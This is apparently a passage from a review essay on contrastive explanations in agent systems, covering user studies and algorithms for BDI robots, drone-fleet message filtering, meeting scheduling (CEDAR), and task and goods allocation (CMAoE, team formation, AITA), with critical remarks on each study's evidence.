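Winikoff ran an online study to test whether people prefer contrastive explanations and whether such explanations help them. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after excluding people who failed attention checks or rated their trust inconsistently. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive explanations and a third none. At the end, everyone saw the full and the contrastive explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

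| What the agent did | Contrastive explanation | Reasons (full / contrastive) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | 5 / 1 | Contrastive |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | 3 / 1 | Contrastive |
| Flipped a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | 4 / 1 | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | 4 / 1 | Full |
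| Gave supplies to a rescuer | It was with the rescuer, held the supplies and had not yet delivered them | 7 / 3 | Neither |
| Flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | 7 / 2 | Neither |

Preferences therefore depended on the scenario. The two groups that received explanations also did not differ significantly in how they rated explanation quality or in whether they thought the level of detail was right.

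The difference in trust was clearer. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042). (The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations in one place, but this doesn't change the order of the groups.) The group without explanations fell in between, at 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. It did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so there is no good evidence that contrastive explanations led to more trust than no explanation.

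Full explanations may even have done harm in the spatula and charging scenarios, where people who received them were less confident that the agent had done the right thing than people who received no explanation (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex. But these two had only four reasons each, and the ones with seven did not significantly lower confidence, so length probably isn't the only cause. These are also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, so people can evidently prefer one explanation to another even when neither helps.

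Contrastive explanations led to more confidence than full ones in the first two scenarios, and to better self-rated understanding in the second. The result for understanding could easily be chance, since it was the only significant one among six scenarios (p = 0.041). In the two scenarios about supplies, the drone's full explanation also mistakenly mentions a task to guide the rescuer, though the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. This mismatch, rather than the extra length, may explain some of the lower trust in the drone.

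### The wrong foil

When the system picks the foil, it can pick one that people don't have in mind, which may have happened in the spatula scenario. Winikoff's foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it, so the reason that separated the two actions was having a spatula. But people may have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment instead of letting it cook. The filter had removed the answer, that the first side was ready, because that is an equally good reason to toss the pancake. Winikoff thinks this mismatch may be why people preferred the full explanation.

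The same account fits the charging scenario. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer, so the obvious question is why it flew off to charge instead. Its battery was low, but the contrastive explanation did not mention this, because the foil was to start charging on the spot. This explanation did name its foil, and people still preferred the full one, so telling people the foil doesn't help much if it isn't the one they care about. Winikoff recommends letting users name it themselves. (Some experimental systems try to predict it.)

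Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, avoided the problem by surveying people about household-robot scenarios in which the expected action was obvious. In one scenario, a person asks a robot to put used cups in the dishwasher. The cups are close by, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first because its door is closed. The 33 participants rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness on a five-point scale. Explanations that gave only the key circumstances averaged 4.38. Adding an unnecessary action lowered the average to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88. Naming only the overall goal averaged 1.59, which supports Winikoff's decision to drop goals that the fact and the foil share.

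People in this survey were also more likely to want an explanation if the action surprised them, and each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds. Wang and colleagues therefore gave their program a list of the actions a person would expect after each action. The robot explains an action only if it is not on the list, then adds it to the list. Such a list could differ from person to person, and it might also help a system guess the foil, though Wang and colleagues did not try this.

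### Which reasons people value

People look for more than brevity in these explanations. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine that a phone assistant buys them a bus ticket home, although they usually walk or cycle, and then to rank five explanations. The favourite combined beliefs with a valuing: no bicycle was available, there was money for a ticket, and the bus was the fastest way home, which the assistant took to be what mattered most to the user. It ranked above two shorter explanations, one with only beliefs and one with only the valuing.

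Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11. This estimate is rough because it comes from five texts about a single situation, but an earlier survey of 109 people about the coffee example also found that valuings mattered. Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that single-reason explanations, which several earlier systems gave, are too short.

The explanations in Winikoff's later study contained only beliefs and goals, with no valuings, and four of the six contrastive ones had just one reason. The short answer in the coffee example, which pairs a belief with a preference, might have been better received than "I have a spatula", but the study did not test an answer of that kind.

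The preference also needs a reason. "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" just restates the choice unless the person learns what was better about the kitchen coffee. Winikoff and colleagues label each option with its quality, cost and distance, so the program can explain that the agent chose worse coffee because it was cheaper and closer.

### Trust in an agent that was right

Trust is well calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability. The agents in Winikoff's scenarios acted sensibly, so higher trust was appropriate. But an explanation that made people trust any agent more, good or bad, would have produced the same result. To distinguish better calibration from a general increase in trust, a study would have to include mistakes, such as a drone that flies off to charge with a full battery, and check whether contrastive explanations lower people's trust in those cases. A short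 explanation might make a mistake easier to spot, or it might omit the belief that was wrong.

The participants were also observers who had no stake in the outcome. They rated how much they trusted the agent and how well they understood it, but did not have to predict its next action or decide whether to step in.

### Filtering messages from a team of robots

Even short explanations add up when they come from a team of robots. *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) presents HAExA, an architecture that puts an assistant agent between the robots and their human supervisor. The paper's example is a fleet of delivery drones. The goal is to keep the total number and length of messages manageable, which is a different problem from finding the fewest reasons for one action.

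A drone sends the assistant an explanation only when its beliefs or intentions have changed by more than a set amount. Usually the message just gives the next step, such as moving to a package. If a big change makes the drone abandon its plan, the message becomes contrastive. For example, it may say that the drone is heading for package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone has delivered package 1. The foil is the drone's earlier plan, which is a good guess at what the supervisor expected, particularly if an earlier message announced that plan. Naming the foil makes these messages longer, whereas in Winikoff's method it shortens the explanation.

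The assistant receives the messages of all the drones, so it can remove contradictions and add facts that no single drone has. It then filters the messages for the supervisor. A static filter drops every message below a set priority. An adaptive filter has three thresholds for the number of messages. Above the lowest, it cuts the "instead of" part from contrastive messages. Above the middle one, it reduces the number of messages, and above the highest it does both.

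Mualla and colleagues tested this on three groups of 30 volunteers, who watched videos of simulated drone deliveries. The busiest video showed ten drones, 27 packages and nine unexpected events in about a minute and a half. Afterwards, participants answered questions about how well they had understood the simulation and how overwhelming it was. They also estimated how many packages the drones had delivered and how many problems had occurred.

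| Group | Packages (actual number: 30) | Problems (actual number: 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Static filter | 15.0 | 3.3 |
| Adaptive filter | 20.1 | 6.1 |
| Adaptive filter and contrastive messages | 24.1 | 7.9 |

The group with both the adaptive filter and contrastive messages did significantly better than the static-filter group on all six of the main questions about understanding and overload, and the group with only the adaptive filter did so on three. But the two adaptive groups did not differ significantly on any of the six questions. The estimates in the table favour the contrastive messages, but Mualla and colleagues report no significance tests for those estimates. So the combination helped, but it is uncertain how much the contrast contributed. Trust did not differ reliably between any of the groups.

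The evidence is too weak to support Mualla and colleagues' conclusion that designers can use contrastive explanations without fear of overwhelming people. Groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest harm, and the adaptive filter may have removed much of the contrast in the busiest video, where overload was most likely.

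## Meeting scheduling: the fewest preferences that justify a time slot

A meeting time is usually a compromise, so the answer to "why three o'clock rather than ten?" depends mostly on other people's calendars. If everyone has a software agent that negotiates for them, the information needed to answer may be spread across several agents. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou et al., 2025) shows how the agents can put together an answer that cites as few preferences as possible.

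### Costs that no single agent can see

Researchers model this kind of problem as distributed constraint optimisation. Each agent controls one or more variables, and each variable takes one value from a list. In scheduling, a variable can represent a meeting, and its values are the available time slots. A constraint assigns a cost to each combination of values for the variables it covers. The cost is high if the times suit people poorly and infinite if somebody would have to be in two meetings at once. The agents exchange messages to look for the combination with the lowest total cost.

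No agent sees every cost. *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (2014) describes a setup in which an agent knows all the details of any constraint it is involved in. To keep a constraint private, an agent has to write it using only its own variables.

Rachmut and colleagues use an example with three agents that have one variable each (x₁, x₂ and x₃). Each variable can be 0 or 1, and each pair of variables shares a constraint. The lowest-cost solution is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, where each constraint has a cost of 1, for a total of 3.

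### When an explanation is valid

A query names the agent that has to answer, one or more variables with their actual values (the fact), and other values for the same variables (the foil). Suppose someone asks the first agent why x₁ is 1 rather than 0. The constraint between x₂ and x₃ costs the same either way, so the explanation ignores it. The other two constraints have these costs:

| Constraint | x₁ = 1 (fact) | x₁ = 0 (foil) |
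|---|---|---|
| Between x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 2 |
| Between x₁ and x₃ | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 5 |

An explanation must list all the costs of the fact but can omit some costs of the foil. It is valid if the listed costs of the foil add up to at least the total cost of the fact. Here the 3 is enough by itself, because setting x₁ to 1 costs 2, while setting it to 0 would cost at least 3. An explanation's length is the number of foil costs it lists, so this one has a length of one. Listing only the 2 would also be valid, because ties are allowed, but it would show only that the foil is no better than the fact.

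This resembles the rule for minimal sufficient explanations of game moves, but without first subtracting one option from the other, so the explanation can include a reason that makes no difference. Suppose Bob's cost is 5 at either of two times, while Ann's is 1 at the chosen time and 3 at the other. The total cost of the chosen time is 6, so a valid explanation has to list both Bob's 5 and Ann's 3 at the other time, although only Ann prefers one time to the other. Under Lipton's difference condition, the explanation should leave Bob out.

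Some queries have no valid explanation because even the complete list of the foil's costs adds up to less than the fact's total. Rachmut and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the solution is k-optimal and the query changes at most k variables. A solution is k-optimal if no change to k or fewer variables would improve it, and switching to a foil with a lower total would be such an improvement. (Pearce and Tambe, in *Quality Guarantees on k-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, count agents instead of variables.)

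### Collecting the costs

An algorithm called CEDAR gathers the reasons. The agent that receives the query first looks up its own constraints on the variables in the query and calculates their costs under the fact and the foil. It then asks every other agent with a variable in the query to do the same. Once all the replies arrive, it adds up the costs for the fact and for the foil. The basic version lists everything it has found.

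CEDAR finds a smallest explanation by sorting the foil's costs and adding them, largest first, until their total reaches the cost of the fact. This method gives a smallest set whenever reasons simply add up, because if the three largest costs fall short, so does every other set of three.

Costs must also be non-negative. Otherwise, the omitted costs could lower the total and make "at least 3" false. The paper's general definition allows negative costs. If the foil's costs in the example were 3 and −2, the 3 would still pass the test against the fact's cost of 2, even though the foil's total would be only 1, making it the better choice. All costs in the paper's experiments were positive, so the problem did not arise there.

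The agents can share the sorting. Each one sorts its own costs, and the agent that has to answer repeatedly takes the largest cost from the fronts of the lists. This still gives a smallest explanation, but two faster variants give up that guarantee:

- One variant takes the first cost from every agent's list, then the second from every list, and so on. Suppose the fact costs 12, one agent's costs for the foil are 9 and 8, and another's are 1 and 1. The variant takes 9, 1 and 8, although 9 and 8 would have been enough. The result is not even subset-minimal.
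- The other variant starts with all the answering agent's own costs and asks other agents for theirs only if it needs more. It begins with the agents that have the most relevant constraints and stops once the total is high enough. This can save messages, but a large cost may sit with an agent it never asks.

In simulations, the basic version was fastest and gave the longest explanations, while the two versions that guarantee a smallest explanation were slowest. The faster variants generally fell in between in both speed and explanation length.

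### When the person's alternative is better

Rachmut and colleagues tested CEDAR on simulated meeting schedules and on random problems, with 100 problems per setting. In the meeting problems, a person's penalty doubled with every slot between the meeting and their preferred time. CEDAR handled 50 agents, and its computation grew linearly with the number of agents. But the solvers could not find optimal schedules for 20 or more agents, so the larger tests used 1-optimal schedules, in which moving any single meeting would not improve the schedule.

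The foil was either random or the best alternative available with the rest of the schedule unchanged. Valid explanations existed for every random foil and for every query about an optimal schedule. For 1-optimal schedules with ten agents and the best alternative as the foil, the results were worse:

| Variables in the query | Queries with a valid explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 79% |
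| 7 | 78% |
| 9 | 81% |

This fits the theorem, which guarantees an explanation for a 1-optimal schedule only if the query changes one variable. CEDAR finds no valid explanation only when the questioner's foil is better than the current schedule, which happened in 14 to 22% of the queries about several variables. A practical system should then offer to switch to the foil.

Failures were rarer in larger problems. For queries about five variables, the share with a valid explanation was 87% with ten agents, 93% with 20, and 99 or 100% with 30 or more. The 87% and the 79% in the table come from the same stated settings, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

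Random foils also needed shorter explanations, because they often put somebody in two meetings at once, and the infinite cost of one such conflict is enough to reject the foil. People are more likely to ask about an alternative that looks good to them. Rejecting that kind of foil takes more reasons, because its cost is closer to that of the actual schedule.

### Do people find fewer reasons easier?

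The paper also reports an online study with 130 people, of whom 127 remained after attention checks. Participants imagined that they had to attend two meetings, M1 and M2. Bob had to attend both, Charlie only M1 and David only M2. Everyone had rated the time slots from 1 (strongly positive) to 7 (strongly negative), and the system wanted the lowest total. It proposed M1 in the afternoon and M2 in the evening. The foil was M1 at noon and M2 in the afternoon. The explanations shown to the two groups together give all the ratings:

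| Whose rating | Proposed schedule | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, M1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bob, M1 | 1 | 7 |
| Charlie, M1 | 1 | 3 |
| Participant, M2 | 3 | 2 |
| Bob, M2 | 1 | 4 |
| David, M2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 22 |

Both groups saw an explanation with two reasons against the alternative: the participant's 4 and Bob's 7 for M1, which add up to 11. One group compared it with an explanation with three reasons, and the other with one with four. The values in the longer explanations also added up to 11.

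Of the people who compared two reasons with three, 64% found two easier to understand (p = 0.024), as did 81% of those who compared two with four (p < 0.001). Similar shares, 64% and 78% respectively, would rather give the shorter explanation to somebody else.

These are judgements of ease, and participants were not asked why the system had rejected the alternative, so the study does not show that people understood the shorter explanation better. The explanations also differed in content. The short one dealt with a single meeting and included a strong objection from Bob, while the longer ones covered both meetings and added up several milder ratings. Every explanation began with all six ratings for the proposed schedule, so people were comparing eight numbers with nine or ten.

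The shorter explanation also made the decision look closer than it was. It gave the alternative's score as at least 11, against 10 for the proposed schedule, but the alternative's full score was 22. Subtracting the two schedules' ratings first would have produced a shorter and more informative explanation: the alternative is nine points worse for Bob, and the only rating it improves is the participant's own for M2, by one point.

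The participant's own ratings add up to 6 under either schedule, so the study could not show whether a short explanation helps someone accept a time that is worse for them but better for everybody else. People are most likely to ask for an explanation in that situation.

### The other meetings stay where they are

CEDAR changes only the variables in the query and holds the rest of the schedule fixed. Suppose Ann asks why a project meeting is at three rather than ten. Bob has a budget meeting at ten, so the foil has an infinite cost, and "Bob is busy at ten" is a valid explanation with one reason. But perhaps the budget meeting could move to eleven with little inconvenience, which would make ten possible. Ann learns from the explanation only that ten is impossible if nothing else moves.

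If the schedule is optimal, moving other meetings can make the foil look less bad, but it can't make it better than the fact, because no complete schedule has a lower cost. With a 1-optimal schedule, the verdict itself may change. Moving the project meeting alone would make things worse, but moving both meetings might be an improvement. Ann could include the budget meeting in her query, but only if she knows about it. (Some methods for dividing tasks re-solve the whole problem around the foil instead.)

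Moving other meetings is a normal part of scheduling. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants that schedule a series of meetings from private calendars. In some of its tasks, the best solution is to move a meeting that was already scheduled, so an assistant has to contact people who aren't invited to the new one. An explanation that treats already scheduled meetings as fixed would miss those solutions.

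### Explaining with a conflict

Many scheduling rules have no numerical penalty and are either kept or broken. For these, programs can look for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were dropped. *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (2020) notes that most research on explaining constraint problems has tried to find such a conflict in problems with no solution.

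*A Logic-Based Framework for Explainable Agent Scheduling Problems* (Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh, 2023) uses the same idea to explain work shifts. To explain a result, the program assumes the opposite and finds a minimal set of constraints that conflicts with that assumption. Suppose an employee, Thanos, asks why he didn't get the Tuesday morning shift. The assumption that he got it conflicts with two facts: Rose has that shift, and no two employees can have the same shift on the same day. Removing either fact would remove the conflict, so the explanation consists of both.

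Rachmut and colleagues see their method as a generalisation of this one to constraints with costs. They assume that the foil has a lower cost than the fact, and the listed costs contradict that assumption. But a minimal unsatisfiable subset is only subset-minimal, while CEDAR with sorting finds a smallest explanation. Both longer explanations in their study were subset-minimal, because removing any rating would have left a total below 10. The study is therefore some evidence that people find a smallest explanation easier than one that is only subset-minimal, though the same doubts apply about what else differed.

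### Reasons that belong to other people

Privacy is one of the main reasons for solving these problems in a distributed way, according to *Privacy Preserving Solution of DCOPs by Local Search*, but an explanation can reveal what the agents kept private. With CEDAR, the agents send their costs to the agent that has to answer, which may then pass them on to the user. Adding the largest costs first makes this worse because it picks out the strongest objections. In the study, the two-reason explanation revealed that Bob had given noon the worst possible rating. Someone who has seen this may exaggerate their own ratings next time to get their way.

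Vasileiou and colleagues give each person access rights to certain constraints. An explanation's privacy loss is the number of its constraints that the questioner has no right to see, and the program should choose the explanation with the lowest loss. In their example, Thanos wanted only morning or afternoon shifts. One explanation is that Rose has Tuesday morning, and another is that Vicky has Tuesday afternoon. Thanos may see Rose's constraints but not Vicky's, so the program gives him the first. But each explanation rules out only one of the two shifts, so he would need both to know why he got neither.

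The algorithm also doesn't quite do what the definition requires. It gives every public constraint a large weight and looks for the conflict with the highest total weight. A conflict with three public constraints and one private one would therefore be chosen over a conflict with two public constraints and no private ones, although the second has no privacy loss.

Vasileiou and colleagues asked 60 people to imagine that a scheduler had ignored their wishes, then to choose between an explanation that gave a colleague's name and private constraint and one that gave only a public rule. About 83% chose the public rule, often because it seemed fairer to everyone, but only 54% of those who chose it were satisfied with it. One possible reason is that a public rule may not be enough to justify the decision. For example, "No two employees can have the same shift" doesn't explain why Rose got the shift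 and Thanos didn't. When there is no fully public explanation, Vasileiou and colleagues suggest removing names and private constraints from the one available, but what is left may no longer justify the decision.

People thus seem to like both short explanations and public ones, but the two can conflict. In simulations by Vasileiou and colleagues, explanations stayed the same length or became shorter as employees gained access to more of each other's constraints. Neither study asked people to choose between a short explanation that reveals a colleague's private constraints and a longer one that doesn't.

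Grouping reasons may help with both. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022) combines reasons of the same type for the same time slot into one sentence, for example saying that several colleagues got a shift because their kind of preference had priority. According to Vasileiou and colleagues, this system also removes references that would identify people. This hides identities better in a large workforce than in a small meeting. If the participant in Rachmut and colleagues' scenario were told that "another person" strongly objected to holding M1 at noon, that person could only be Bob or Charlie.

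A designer could also check for leaks before anyone asks a question. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (2025) presents a formal language for stating what a system must be able to explain and what it must keep private, and a prototype that verifies both requirements for systems with up to several thousand states.

Keeping costs private from the start can make the schedule itself worse. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints in 6.3% of its messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models. When costs varied, it revealed relatively little about its calendar and had the least even division of extra costs of the seven models tested. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and had the most even division, so secrecy alone does not explain the unevenness. Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 Mini withheld the information its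 teammates needed to share the burden fairly. CEDAR would need the same information to explain the result.

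## Dividing tasks and goods: comparing the allocation with the one a person wanted

When a program divides tasks or goods among several people, someone unhappy with their share may ask why they didn't get something else. One answer is to find an allocation that gives them what they wanted and show what everyone else would lose. CEDAR, the algorithm for explaining meeting times, changes only the meetings the question mentions. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2024) introduces CMAoE, which solves the whole problem again with the foil as a requirement, so everything else can change too. The idea comes from automated planning, where *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) used it to explain plans.

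### Solving the problem again with the foil

The running example is a version of the knapsack problem. Several people share a storage depot with limited space. Each person gives each of their items a utility, which is a number for how much they want to store it. The program then picks the set of items that fits in the depot and has the highest total utility.

Suppose the program stores Bob's bed but not Alice's, and Alice asks why. CMAoE adds a rule that her bed must be in the depot and solves the problem again. With only this rule, the new allocation could differ from the old one in many ways that have little to do with the bed, so CMAoE also penalises changes. It looks for the allocation that maximises

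α × (total utility) − β × (number of changes)

where a change is an item that enters or leaves the depot, and the weights α and β set how much each part counts. For problems that minimise a cost f, the general form is

min αf(x′) + βz(S)

where x′ is the new solution and z(S) is the number of differences between it and the original solution S.

In the example, the only differences are that Alice's bed, worth 2, is added and Bob's bed, worth 4, is removed. CMAoE can give an "abstract" explanation, which states only the overall loss of 2, or a "full" explanation, which lists every change with its value, grouped by person. (Unlike the full explanations discussed so far, this kind already compares the fact with a foil.) An explanation's length is the number of changes, so the length here is two.

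The original allocation is optimal, so the foil is never better. Zehtabi and colleagues assume that the foil is possible. If Alice's bed were too big for the depot, there would be no new allocation to compare. Solving the second problem was faster than solving the first for some kinds of problem and slower for others, but rarely by more than a factor of ten.

### The smallest loss or the fewest changes

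The weights α and β determine which alternative Alice sees. If α is much larger than β, CMAoE finds the allocation with the highest total utility that includes her bed, and counts changes only to break ties. If β is much larger, it finds the one with the fewest changes and uses total utility to break ties.

Suppose there are two ways to make room for Alice's bed: removing Bob's bed, worth 4, or removing a chair and a lamp, worth 3 together. The quality-first version removes the chair and the lamp, which takes three changes and has a net loss of 1 point of utility. The fewest-changes version removes Bob's bed, which takes two changes and has a net loss of 2 points. The shorter explanation accurately describes its own allocation, but it makes Alice's request seem to require a larger loss of utility than it does.

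Zehtabi and colleagues compared the two versions on 100 randomly chosen questions for each of four problems: the knapsack problem, sharing out tasks, seating wedding guests with people they like, and planning vehicle routes. Both versions gave explanations of the same length and the same relative loss for 67 of the knapsack questions, 39 of the seating questions, 30 of the task questions and 9 of the routing questions. Including near matches, where the two differed by less than 30%, the numbers are 77, 49, 30 and 33. These add up to 189 of the 400 questions, which is too few to support Zehtabi and colleagues' conclusion that there is usually no big difference. Only the knapsack problem has a clear majority, and the choice of weights often matters for the other three.

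Even the fewest-changes version may give more reasons than it needs to. It minimises the distance between two allocations and then lists every difference, without checking which differences are enough to justify the decision. An example from the user study, which appears in a longer version of the paper (2023), shows how much it could leave out. Tal asks why the depot doesn't include Tal's bed, which is worth 4 and would take up 25 of the 55 units of space. To make room, the program would have to remove seven items:

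| Owner | Items removed | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ziv | Fridge, table | 8 |
| Gefen | Chair | 4 |
| Tal | Computer, fan | 2 |
| Aviv | Clothes | 2 |
| Dagan | Lamp | 1 |

The losses add up to 17 and the bed adds 4, so the total falls by 13. The threshold rule for explaining game moves would stop after the first row, because 8 is more than 4. Tal could be told that if the bed were stored, Ziv would lose a fridge and a table that are together worth twice as much to Ziv as the bed is to Tal. That would be enough, because the other removals only make the foil worse.

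### Why these people are in this team

*Building Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Agent Team Formation* (Georgara, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Sierra, 2022) applies the same approach to teams. Its program runs on top of an existing team-formation algorithm without changing it. The program offers 13 question templates, such as "Why is this agent not assigned to this task?" and "Why are these two not in the same team?" It turns each question into a rule that forbids what the person asked about if it happened, or requires it if it didn't. It then reruns the algorithm with a large penalty for any team that breaks the rule.

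In one example, a professor divides 20 students into five teams of four, each with its own project. The algorithm considers skills, balance of personalities and students' preferences. The professor asks why student 15 is on the pathfinder project, in which students build agents to explore simulated planets. The professor hasn't named a foil, so the program rules out this assignment and compares the original allocation with the best alternative it can find. Some questions need several runs because there are several ways to undo what the person asked about. For example, to explain why four students form a team, the program separates each of the six possible pairs in turn.

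In the new allocation, student 15 moves to the energy project. Four other students also change teams, although swapping student 15 with one member of the energy team would have kept every team at four. The program has no penalty for changes, so it has no reason to prefer the simpler swap. It keeps the answer manageable by summarising the result at three levels:

- For the individual, student 15 would have to work on a project for which they are less skilled.
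- For the teams, two of the five projects would get much less skilled teams, one would get a less compatible team, and two would stay the same.
- For the whole class, the match would be 99.98% worse on skills, 53.62% worse on personality and 7.37% worse on preferences, or 36.08% worse overall.

The first answer suits the student, and the last the professor. The 99.98% figure needs careful interpretation because Georgara and colleagues multiply the teams' scores in their experiments to score the whole allocation, so one or two very poor matches can bring the overall score close to zero even if the other teams are unaffected.

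The explanations also list only the attributes on which the original allocation is better. If student 15 would have liked the energy project more, the explanation omits this, even though it may be why someone asked.

Georgara and colleagues tested the program on 20 artificial problems. Explanations for individuals averaged about one attribute in length, and those for the whole allocation averaged about three. For several question types, the individual average was below one, so in some cases the program found no attribute at that level that favoured its decision. This is expected because the best allocation for the group can be worse for the person asking. A readability formula rated most of the explanations at between eighth-grade and final-year high-school level. The formula counts long sentences and complex words, so it can't show whether a student would understand the reason. Georgara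 and colleagues left testing with people for future work.

### Does an explanation make a bad result easier to accept?

Zehtabi and colleagues tested CMAoE on people. They recruited 207 computer science students and gave each of them two or three scenarios from the four kinds of problem. Every scenario gave the participant a very poor result so that they had a reason to complain. Participants rated their satisfaction with the result and their desire to complain on five-point scales, read one explanation, and then rated both again.

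There were three types of explanation. The placebo was "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated." In the knapsack scenario, the abstract explanation told Tal only that total utility would decrease, without a figure. The full explanation gave the loss of 13 and the list of items. All the explanations came from the quality-first version of CMAoE, so they were not the shortest ones it could produce. Average satisfaction with the result was as follows:

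| Problem | Before | After placebo | After abstract | After full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 1.52 | 1.58 | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Task allocation | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.70 | 2.59 |
| Wedding seating | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| Vehicle routes | 2.14 | 2.04 | 2.63 | 2.92 |

Zehtabi and colleagues report that both real explanations raised satisfaction significantly more than the placebo in all four domains. The desire to complain also fell more. In the knapsack scenario, for example, it fell from 4.32 to 2.97 after the full explanation but only to 4.11 after the placebo. The result for task allocation is less certain than the others, because the overall test of whether the type of explanation mattered just missed significance there (p = 0.08 for satisfaction and 0.07 for complaints). No group's average satisfaction reached 3, the middle of the scale, so people were still dissatisfied on average.

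Participants rated the full explanation significantly higher than the abstract one only for wedding seating and vehicle routes, so Zehtabi and colleagues' general conclusion that people prefer more detailed explanations holds in two of the four domains. They suggest that the other two problems are simpler, so the extra detail adds less. In task allocation, people who read the abstract explanation were slightly more satisfied with the result than those who read the full one, and slightly less inclined to complain.

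This is consistent with the finding of Rachmut and colleagues that people judged shorter explanations easier to understand, since an explanation can be easy to understand and still have too little detail to satisfy people. But we can't infer the best length from the study, because it compared a long list with no list and didn't test anything in between, such as the single line about Ziv's fridge and table.

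### Contrastive or counterfactual?

In a second study, 40 computer science students and graduates compared CMAoE's full explanations with counterfactual ones from a method by Korikov and Beck, which show how a person's own inputs would have had to differ for them to get what they wanted.

Counterfactual advice is useful only if the person can act on it. With everything else unchanged, Tal would have had to rate the bed at 17 or more, on a scale that ended at 5. Zehtabi and colleagues left out vehicle routing because the method would have suggested moving places closer together on the map, and task allocation because the method could not handle it. Where a higher rating would have worked, people can learn from a counterfactual explanation how to get their way by exaggerating.

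| | Satisfaction before | After CMAoE | After counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 1.37 | 2.68 | 2.19 |
| Wedding seating | 3.23 | 3.09 | 3.00 |

Zehtabi and colleagues say these results confirm their hypothesis that CMAoE improves satisfaction more than counterfactual explanations. The figures don't support this. For wedding seating, average satisfaction fell slightly after both kinds of explanation (from 3.23 to 3.09 with CMAoE). According to the appendices of the longer version, the change in satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two methods in either domain (p = 0.2 for knapsack and 0.9 for seating).

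CMAoE had an advantage in the knapsack scenario. The desire to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05, compared with 3.81 for the counterfactual explanations (p = 0.01). Participants also rated CMAoE higher on all seven statements about the quality of the explanation, such as whether it was satisfying, complete and sufficiently detailed. In the seating scenario, there was no significant difference on any statement, and the counterfactual explanations scored slightly higher on two of them. Each group had only about 20 people.

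### Showing how colleagues would respond

CMAoE and the team-formation program both reassign other people to fit the foil, but neither checks whether those people would agree. Bob, for example, might refuse to give up his bed. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2024) use such a refusal as the explanation in *Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?* Their program, AITA, simulates a negotiation over who does which tasks, and uses it both to choose the allocation and to explain it.

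Each person has a cost for each task, and AITA has a cost for how badly the team as a whole performs. AITA makes the first offer, and each person can accept or reject it. If anyone rejects it, the next person offers the best allocation for them that nobody has offered yet. A person accepts an offer if they don't expect to do better by holding out. AITA works out what everyone would accept by backward induction, starting from the last possible offer and working backwards. This gives a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by acting differently at any point in the negotiation.

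In one example, two people share five tasks. Call them Ann and Bob. AITA gives Ann tasks 1, 3 and 4, and gives Bob tasks 2 and 5. Bob thinks that task 5 is as much work as the other four together, so he asks why he can't do only that one. AITA replies with a negotiation tree, which here has three steps:

1. Bob proposes to do only task 5, and this is rejected.
2. AITA offers him tasks 4 and 5, and this is also rejected.
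3. Ann proposes that Bob do tasks 2, 4 and 5, and everyone accepts.

Bob's own proposal would leave him worse off, because he would end up with task 4 on top of the two he already has. In CMAoE's explanation, by contrast, Tal learns that other people would lose. A reason like Bob's may be more persuasive to somebody who cares mainly about their own workload.

The others respond to the foil here, but only in a simulation. The simulation assumes that AITA has everyone's true costs, and that everyone acts in their own interest and reasons perfectly about later offers. The prediction would be wrong if, for example, Ann agreed to Bob's first proposal as a favour. The explanation would still be faithful to how AITA reached its decision, because the same kind of negotiation produced the allocation.

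Zahedi and colleagues argue that AITA can always refute a foil in this way, because if the foil led to an allocation that was better for Bob and acceptable to everyone, AITA would have chosen that allocation in the first place. Their proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't address a difference between the two negotiations. The one that produced the original allocation begins with AITA's offer, while the one in the explanation begins with Bob's and excludes the original allocation. The order of offers can change the outcome of bargaining, so the proof needs to show that it doesn't here.

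An explanation's length is the number of offers in the simulated negotiation, and AITA isn't designed to minimise it. With two people and five projects, an explanation could have had up to 31 offers, but the longest in the simulations had eight. Explanations were longer when people underestimated how costly tasks were for their colleagues. People who overestimated those costs had fewer questions, because they expected their colleagues to reject any alternative. Some people asked for explanations even when they knew everyone's costs, because they were assumed to consider only alternatives that moved a single task.

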